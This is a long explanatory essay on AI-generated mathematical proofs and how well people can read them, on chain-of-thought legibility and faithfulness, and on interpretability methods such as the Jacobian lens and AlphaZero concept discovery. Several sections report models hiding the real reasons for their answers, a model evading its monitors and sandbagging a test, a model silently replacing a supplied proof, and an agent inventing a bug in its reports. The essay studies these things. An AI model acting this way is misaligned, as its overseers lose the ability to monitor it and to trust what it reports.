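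2. It chooses systems that contain many numbers of size exactly 1 in every coordinate. As f grows, the supply of these special numbers grows exponentially.
3. It takes all the grid points in a bounded region. Adding a special number to one of these points gives another grid point, often in the same region.
4. It keeps only one coordinate of each point. A complex number is a point in the plane, so the two points from the previous step are now exactly 1 apart.

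The number of points is at most C^f for some constant C, and the number of pairs per point is at least c^f for some constant c greater than 1. c^f equals C^f raised to a power ε that is the same for every f. This disproves the conjecture, even though ε can be very small. In the example that Alon and colleagues work out, ε is about 6 × 10^-38, so n^ε doesn't reach 2 until n has around 5 × 10^36 digits.

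OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians behind the paper, to check the original proof because he knew the number theory it used. He soon convinced himself that it was correct. Another of the nine, Victor Wang, thinks it helped that the argument was short, since people might have been less willing to check a longer one. A student with a semester or two of graduate algebraic number theory can follow it.

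The mathematicians also improved the proof. The model had used many ordinary prime numbers to build its number systems, and Will Sawin saw that one was enough. He also explained why people had probably missed the construction. If you keep the number system fixed and enlarge the region, as Erdős did, every system gives the same bound, so you see no sign that changing systems would help. Sawin then tried to extend the idea to two related problems and found serious obstacles. He could simplify the proof and say where its idea stops working, which is good evidence that he understood it. Other people soon began working on the size of ε. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) lists an online discussion that began the day after the announcement, and a paper by Sawin with an explicit bound.

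The main fault was in the references. Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that very similar ideas were already in the literature and had not been credited. She said this would be malpractice for a human who knew of those results.

The proof may not have been beyond people. Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent on the model's proof, if anyone had persuaded them to look for one. Erdős had believed the conjecture, so most people had tried to prove it. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. His first hint for this proof is to look for a counterexample. He guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for the best human proof on a closely related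 problem.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is to determine whether a smooth flow that follows these equations can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force stays smooth. In C and D, a flow can break down under a smooth outside force.

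OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem, which concern whether smooth solutions can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Whether they can break down without an outside force remains open.

About 10,000 copies of a model, working as agents that could message one another, produced the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would take a person more than 800 years to read at 300 tokens a minute without stopping. Mathematicians can study only the paper, and many struggled with it. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*. He complained that it doesn't mark which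 parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

People have a rough picture of how the proof works. Quanta Magazine reports that it relies heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but couldn't keep the outside force smooth. OpenAI describes its solution as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, while enormous terms in the equations cancel and leave a smooth force. Experts had been missing this cancellation step, and a reader can picture the solution without knowing why the terms cancel.

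The paper might have been clearer with more time. The agents finished on 5 September and OpenAI published three days later, just after Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had announced related results. OpenAI denies using their work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had hurried too, and Buckmaster apologised for one of their papers, calling it "AI slop". Gómez-Serrano thinks the OpenAI proof could help the field after serious rewriting. He said mathematicians already generally accept the result as correct because the Lean code compiles.

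### The code and the paper

The Lean code doesn't show that the paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked for the same proof in Lean, the model used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change. Lean accepted the result, which confirms the theorem but not the proof they had supplied.

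They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper limits how sharply the solution of an auxiliary equation can vary, given how sharply its input varies. The lemma requires control of m + 4 derivatives of the input to control the first m derivatives of the solution. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean code also uses a different argument to bound the effect of pressure and gets a different formula, and neither formula can easily be derived from the other.

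Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

If so, people are studying one argument while Lean has checked another, and a mathematician who wants to use the paper's version of the lemma still has to check it by hand. The mismatch arises because a model translating a proof into Lean keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, using the paper only as a guide. Nothing tests whether the two arguments agree, and if the paper contains a mistake, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

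Translating the Lean code back into English might produce a readable proof, but somebody would have to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. People could still check a particular paper. The team found the differences in this one with GPT-6 Astra's help and careful reading by hand, work they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

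### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. The next day it withdrew three, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. The Indian Express reported in mid-October that 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or about 42%, had formal proofs in Lean. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI also amended several other manuscripts because of mistakes that invalidated their results.

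These corrections don't show the overall error rate, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts by then. At a week per manuscript, one referee would need nearly 14 years to review them all, and a single long technical paper can take years.

Lee's colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee also asked an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and it described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". That is poor evidence of an error, because a weaker model may reject a correct proof that it can't follow.

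The writing matters much more for the 419 manuscripts without a formal proof. Mathematicians could believe the Navier–Stokes theorem while they struggled with the paper, because it had a Lean proof. If an unreadable manuscript has no such proof, they have little reason to believe its theorem or to spend weeks checking it.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but nobody had shown that the full theory makes mathematical sense. Another of the Millennium Prize Problems asks for a proof that it does and that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero, a property physicists call the mass gap.

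On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first part. It published its other results that day in full, but gave this proof to a committee of five physicists, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, objected in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that the announcement didn't say exactly what OpenAI had proved. He also reported that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI on such releases had called for it to release the details immediately.

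On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean code. Mint reports that the physicists had checked whether the code corresponded to the problem, a check that Lean leaves to people. But they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They released the manuscript later in November, after more criticism of the secrecy.

Woit then raised a more serious objection, that the theorem isn't what the prize problem asks for. To construct the theory, mathematicians start with a finite grid in place of space and time, so that every quantity is well defined. They then make the grid finer and larger, and hope that the results approach a limit. One kind of argument shows that some sequence of grids has a limit, but not that other sequences lead to the same one. For example, the numbers 0.1, 0.9, 0.01, 0.99, 0.001, 0.999 and so on all lie between 0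 and 1, so some selection of them must approach a limit, but the limit can be 0 or 1 depending on the selection.

In the official description of the problem, Jaffe and Edward Witten say that this kind of existence proof doesn't count unless it also establishes further properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that OpenAI says in its paper that it proves neither that the limit is unique nor that there is a mass gap. Given that wording, Woit's objection looks strong, at least against the claim to have solved half of the prize problem.

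According to Mint, however, the committee, which includes Jaffe, judged that the model had cleared the first of the problem's two hurdles. Witten, who is not on the committee, called the proof a "very important milestone". One of Woit's readers had pointed out in October that there seems to be no standard list of tests for whether a construction is Yang–Mills theory, so someone might build a much simpler theory in a complicated way without noticing. Lean can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which statement to prove.

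### Earlier computer-assisted proofs

For fifty years, mathematicians have relied on proofs that nobody could check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the theorem to a large number of cases and had a computer check them. According to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, confidence in the proof grew over time, helped by a simpler version that still needed a computer. A formal proof followed in 2005. Nobody has yet found a proof short enough to check without a computer.

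Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees still couldn't certify all of it, so Hales set out to have a computer check the entire proof. That took about 20 work-years and around 500,000 lines of code.

In both cases, people had designed the argument and knew why the calculations would settle the question, so they could explain the plan and hand over the routine parts. Readers of the Navier–Stokes paper have to work out for themselves which parts are routine.

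Formal proofs have also become much cheaper. In September, Anthropic's Claude translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166 pages. The system took 17 hours, so he concludes that the cost fell about ten-thousandfold. But those 17 hours don't measure how much computing the system used. One of his readers guessed that the job cost $1 million to $2 million, about a tenth of what the human work would have cost.

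### Is an unreadable proof worth having?

Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, argued in a lecture on 9 October that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but aren't their destination. Mathematicians often learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final answer. He warned that if machines reach the answers too soon, people may never explore other approaches. He called further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics".

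Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes formal proof, is less troubled by proofs that no single person understands. He told Live Science that some papers have twenty authors who each understand only their own part. "Nobody understands the whole thing. And that's fine," he said. In his example, though, each part has an author who understands it and can explain it to the others, while an unread machine proof may have parts that no person has ever understood.

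A checked result can be useful before anyone understands it. An engineer may only need to know that a formula is correct, not why. For researchers, a formal proof shows that a difficult paper is worth reading, which is why so many of them are still working through the Navier–Stokes paper. It can also help them decide what to look for. If a program had certified decades ago that Erdős's conjecture was false, even with an unreadable proof, mathematicians could have stopped trying to prove it and started looking for a counterexample. Wood estimates that the right experts might then have found one quite quickly.

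That kind of help would be much less useful for Navier–Stokes. Experts already expected a breakdown, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had come close to constructing one. They lacked a way to keep the force smooth, and a bare certificate that one exists doesn't explain how it works. Tao's objection therefore seems strongest where people already had a good idea of the answer and wanted the method. It would be weaker if machines kept producing proofs that people could understand as quickly as the unit-distance one. But the four-colour theorem suggests that a readable proof may never come.

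### Why the proofs were hard to read

There is no clear evidence yet that any of these proofs contains an idea people couldn't grasp. The unit-distance proof combined known methods from number theory. The Navier–Stokes proof builds on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the Yang–Mills proof on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. The obvious difficulties are length, haste and poor explanation. But mathematicians don't yet understand the two long proofs as well as the short one, so the long ones could still contain a stranger idea.

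Before these proofs appeared, Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would once also have been a terrible writer, "But AI has broken that signal." He was worried about false proofs that read well. The Navier–Stokes paper seems to have the opposite problem, a true theorem in a paper that several mathematicians found almost unreadable. Training models to write legibly would probably help with this more than making them better at mathematics.

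OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction, so these proofs can't show what prediction achieves by itself. The Navier–Stokes agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and staff directed them to particular statements of the problem and passed useful findings from one group to another. The unit-distance proof is a somewhat simpler case because a single model produced the mathematics in one attempt, but the model still wrote a long chain of thought first. To measure how much prediction contributed, researchers could give the underlying base models the same problems, tools and number of attempts.

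## Reading a model's written reasoning and its internals

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right might still find a mistake in the reasoning behind it. A reasoning model's chain of thought often contains guesses and false starts that its answer leaves out. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis could read its chain of thought and find that the model had misread a blood test.

People can check a model's answer by reading its chain of thought only if the text is legible, meaning a competent reader can follow it, and faithful, meaning the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. A model may record exactly how it reached an answer in abbreviations that readers don't understand, or it may clearly state reasons that had nothing to do with the answer.

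### Why models reason in readable language

A base model learned to continue texts that people wrote for other people. If it starts to work through a sum in writing, the most likely continuation is the kind of working that people write. It also has no practice at writing any other kind. To use a private code, a model would have to learn to write notes that help it later and to read them. Prediction training doesn't reward this, because the correct next token is always the one the author wrote, whether or not it would have helped the model. A base model's written reasoning therefore probably helps it in much the same way as it would help a person.

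However, one prompt with two worked examples led a model to better answers than some human-written prompts did, although the reasoning in both examples was wrong. In one example, a car had to go six times as fast to cover the same distance in half the time. Such examples may help by showing what form an answer should take. People also leave reasoning out of what they write. An answer key, for example, gives only the results, so a model that learns to predict answer keys has to do the calculations internally, where no reader will see them.

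Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers removes the pressure to keep written reasoning readable. A model asked for the third angle of a triangle earns the same reward for answering 40 degrees whether it first writes "the angles add up to 180 degrees, so the third is 40", "tri 180 → 40" or a string of nonsense. If developers also penalise long reasoning, the abbreviation scores higher than the full sentence. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model discourages this shift away from readable reasoning.

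*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training small models on mathematics while varying this penalty, the length limit and the temperature. Several set-ups, especially those with high temperatures, produced models that were highly accurate but wrote nonsensical tokens as they reasoned. A high temperature makes odd tokens more common during training, and the reward may then reinforce those that happen to precede a right answer.

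Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, chains of thought can become more informative early in training on checkable answers. This depends heavily on the data, including its diversity and whether it includes practice at following instructions.

### How often the reasoning is illegible

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having an AI rater score a model's written reasoning on hard tasks the model has solved. The rater scores legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. The scores are meant as an early warning, not as a test of models that try to hide something. Legibility also depends on the reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning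 Models*, study it between models of different ability, because developers use some models to monitor others.

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often wrote gibberish. R1 made three attempts at each of 100 difficult science questions, and GPT-4o graded how illegible its reasoning was. But R1 is an open model that many companies run on their own servers, and a company can set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Jose's code and another company's copy of R1:

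| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Attempts scoring 7 or more | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (nostalgebraist's run) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly right. As far as nostalgebraist could tell at a glance, none of the reasoning in the second run was meaningfully illegible.

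In Jose's run, the gibberish was worst on hard questions. On questions where the illegibility score averaged 7 or more, Targon's copy got 78% of its answers wrong and Novita's copy got 48% wrong. Novita's copy usually got 28.8% wrong, so these questions were harder than average. But difficulty alone can't explain the gibberish, because Novita's copy wrote readable text on these questions too.

It isn't clear whether illegible text helps a model. In Jose's run, 71% of the most illegible attempts ended in a wrong answer. Jose accepted that the R1 results didn't support some of the paper's claims, but replied that illegible reasoning might be better than none, even if readable reasoning would be better still. When Jose had models try each of 100 questions 100 times, their more legible attempts were no more likely to be right overall. Legibility did matter on many individual questions, but it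 helped on some and hurt on others.

The graders' scores may also be unreliable. Readers told Jose that GPT-4o had given high illegibility scores to some text that was readable but hard to follow. AI graders disagree with one another, and may rate a text as less legible for switching into Chinese even if the Chinese makes sense.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* notes that illegible reasoning has turned up in OpenAI's models but is hard to reproduce in open ones. For example, o3 repeated phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one reader agreed that such text is strange but said the published examples were cherry-picked. Readers also disagreed about Anthropic's models, which reason in plain English. Some took this as evidence that reasoning doesn't drift from ordinary language by default. Others thought Anthropic's training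 had pushed the text to stay readable. If so, these models show that developers can keep reasoning readable, but not that it would stay readable without that training.

### Readable reasoning that leaves out the real reasons

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers often change the question and see whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when told that a professor thinks the answer is C. The hint probably changed the answer, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that reasoning models often used such hints without mentioning them.

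Researchers can also test whether a model relies on its chain of thought by altering it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts a mistake into step 3, it probably wasn't relying on step 3. Faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

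Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For instance, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" It might compare the rivers' lengths in the first answer and the size of their basins in the second. Someone who saw only one of the answers would have no reason to doubt it. Reasoning models did this less often than other models but weren't entirely faithful.

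Written reasoning can also mislead by omission. If a model recommends refusing a loan, its reasoning might correctly list the applicant's income and debts as factors but omit the postcode, which also affected the recommendation. *Lie to Me* cites a study that separates monitorability from faithfulness because reasoning can look faithful while leaving out a key factor.

A mistake in the reasoning is therefore a useful warning to a reader who can't judge the answer, but the absence of mistakes is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

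### GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls the content of its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to, for example while deliberately doing badly on a test.

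OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The company also found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text, and it thinks this suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This makes sense if a model has to write down intermediate results to work through many steps, because a long plan would then leave more evidence in the text than a short one.

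A different design could weaken that safeguard. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass a text through the same layers several times. Each pass lets the model take more steps without writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer see any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the company's chief scientist that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

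### Chess concepts from inside AlphaZero

Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a network, regardless of what it writes. The most direct test of whether people can learn something new this way used AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind trained only by having it play against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that do not appear in human games and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

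AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and a search program uses the network to compare possible lines of play. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and looked for new ones in four steps:

1. They took positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, one considerably stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Any concept that explains such a difference probably emerged late in training.
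2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, that gives the preferred line a score at least as high at every step:

   minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the list of numbers for a position in the preferred line, and z⁻ is the list for the matching position in a rejected line. The weights v then stand for something that the preferred line has more of. For something AlphaZero was avoiding, the inequality is reversed.
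3. They tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The earlier version trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. A useful concept should improve its play more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
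4. They tested whether each remaining concept was new, using 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In one late layer of the network, the human positions varied in 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's in 8,269. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

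Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both tests.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. The players first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, then tried four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. A player solved a puzzle by choosing AlphaZero's move.

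| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's move left a weakness near Black's king, which let White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing its analysis. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on the concept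 at first, and later solved two of the four new ones.

Another concept involved taking control of more of the board instead of winning back a lost pawn. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind before studying the concept but missed its move in a similar puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues think people may need more examples to learn this concept because they give more weight to king safety and the value of the pieces.

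### What the grandmasters learned

The study suggests that a machine can have useful knowledge that the best human players lack but can partly learn from a few examples. It doesn't show that the players could explain what they learned. The grandmasters could explain individual moves once they had seen the analysis, but no one asked them to define the concept behind a set of puzzles. The researchers found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them, and roughly described one as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The grandmasters learned to use some of AlphaZero's ideas in new positions, which is only part of understanding them.

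It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts themselves. Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group that practised on random positions. Seeing any of AlphaZero's surprising moves might have led them to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it matters less for players who already search for unusual ideas. They also saw grandmasters mention AlphaZero's move in the final round and then choose a more familiar one.

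The figures are uncertain too. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But the total gain was 11 puzzles across 13 concepts, and scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so the usual standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32. The gain might still be more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because they had only four players.

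The test also couldn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had discarded every concept they couldn't teach to a weaker network. Many of the discarded concepts were probably familiar or useless, but some may have been too complicated to teach.

Chess may also be an unusually easy subject for this kind of teaching, because the grandmasters had studied it for most of their lives and AlphaZero could supply a strong move for any position. A model that predicted drug trials couldn't give a doctor such reliable examples, since nobody would know the right answers without running the trials. But a language model has one advantage over AlphaZero. It learned from human writing, so more of its concepts may already have names.

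### Words that a model might write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for reading some of these concepts. As a language model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. The researchers calculated how a small change to this list would affect what the model writes, now or later in the text. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts, to find out which words the numbers generally lead to and not just what they did in one text:

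J = average of (change in the final layer's numbers ÷ small change in this layer's numbers)

The Jacobian lens multiplies a layer's numbers by J and converts the result into scores for tokens, which gives a ranked list of words that the model is ready to write. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the request or the reply. In other tests, the lens showed that a model had detected a bug in some code or identified a protein's function from its sequence.

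These words stand for only a small part of what the model computes, typically tens of concepts at once. The model can use them flexibly. Anthropic explains that once "France" is active, the model can go on to France's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed this part of the model's activity, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it had trouble with complex reasoning.

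The lens can show things that the written text omits. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its reply so that it favored the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent inside the model, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When they instead started the reply with a factual mistake, or with a preference that made no sense for the person in question, the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

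To test whether these internal words affect what a model does, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles when someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions by asking for progress reports on work in which an AI agent had made up a software bug. A grader scored each report from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (presented the bug as real). The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed words such as "honestly" and "truth" from the model's internal activity, the score rose to 0.22, so most of the improvement had depended on these words.

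The base model already had the structure, so training on prediction alone is enough to produce it. Learning to predict human text therefore leads a model to do some of its silent reasoning with concepts it could put into words. People can follow that reasoning more easily, at least where the words exist.

### What may remain outside the words

The lens can show a concept directly only if the concept has a one-token name. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, shows up as two separate words that the reader has to connect. A concept that people have never had would have no name, so it might appear as several loosely related words or not appear at all.

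The lens also produces words without grammar, so a reader can't tell from "dog", "man" and "bite" who bit whom. Gurnee and colleagues think that the model may combine its concepts in ways that the lens can't show. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's output is mostly unreadable. Some lists of words from later layers also make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise or something that people fail to recognise.

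A model can do calculations that have become automatic without using the words at all. A harmful habit could become automatic in this way if training reinforced it for long enough, so Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring a model. The same could happen with a judgement that one experimental result is likelier than another, if the model bases it on thousands of faint patterns.

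Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's concepts without needing names for them. They suggest that their method could be adapted to other systems, but they haven't tried it. It would be harder to tell which concepts are useful in language models, because few subjects have an equivalent of AlphaZero's search for comparing two lines of thought. Even if researchers found a useful concept, they would still have to get the model to report it honestly in human terms, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

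### Can people learn superhuman concepts?

On an optimistic view, people could learn most of what a superhuman system knows with good teaching. The 2023 version of the AlphaZero study concluded that the program's knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". McGrath and colleagues' results also support this view, because a network that never saw a human game still developed many human concepts. If good chess ideas tend to be ones that people also find, the network's other ideas may not be too strange for people to understand. Similarly, mathematicians soon simplified and explained the short proof about unit distances.

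*Limits to legibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason for pessimism. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that plays Go, combines a search with a neural network. People can read the search because it is a sequence of board positions, but the network's judgement of a position is more like an intuition based on a huge number of games. AlphaGo could show a player the moves it predicts, but there might be no short explanation of why the final position is good.

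Each view may be right about a different part of the same system. A grandmaster can learn to provoke a pawn before retreating a bishop, but can't learn to calculate as many lines as AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues accept that computing power can't be taught, though a machine may use it to find ideas that people can learn.

Better evidence for the optimistic view would come from teaching people a random sample of a system's concepts, instead of the most teachable ones, and comparing them with people who studied other examples from the same system. The first group should do better on new problems months later and be able to explain what they learned to someone who hasn't seen the system. Success would be most helpful in a subject like medicine, where the examples are less reliable than in chess. Researchers could also measure how much of the system's advantage people gain. If people learned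 every named concept and still predicted no better than before, the important knowledge would not be in those concepts.

The pessimistic view is harder to confirm, because a lesson may fail through poor teaching, and four puzzles are very few. Stronger evidence would be a concept that another network learned quickly from a set of examples, but that many experts failed to learn from the same set after months of study and several kinds of teaching.

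Researchers could also test how much accuracy an explanation loses when they shorten it. Suppose a model predicts a disease from 5,000 genes. A doctor could check any one gene's effect but couldn't keep all 5,000 in mind. If ten genes gave nearly all the accuracy, the doctor could learn just those. If accuracy fell steadily as researchers removed genes, there might be no short explanation. But someone might still discover that 4,000 of the genes matter because they affect the same process in the liver, and the doctor could learn that in a sentence.
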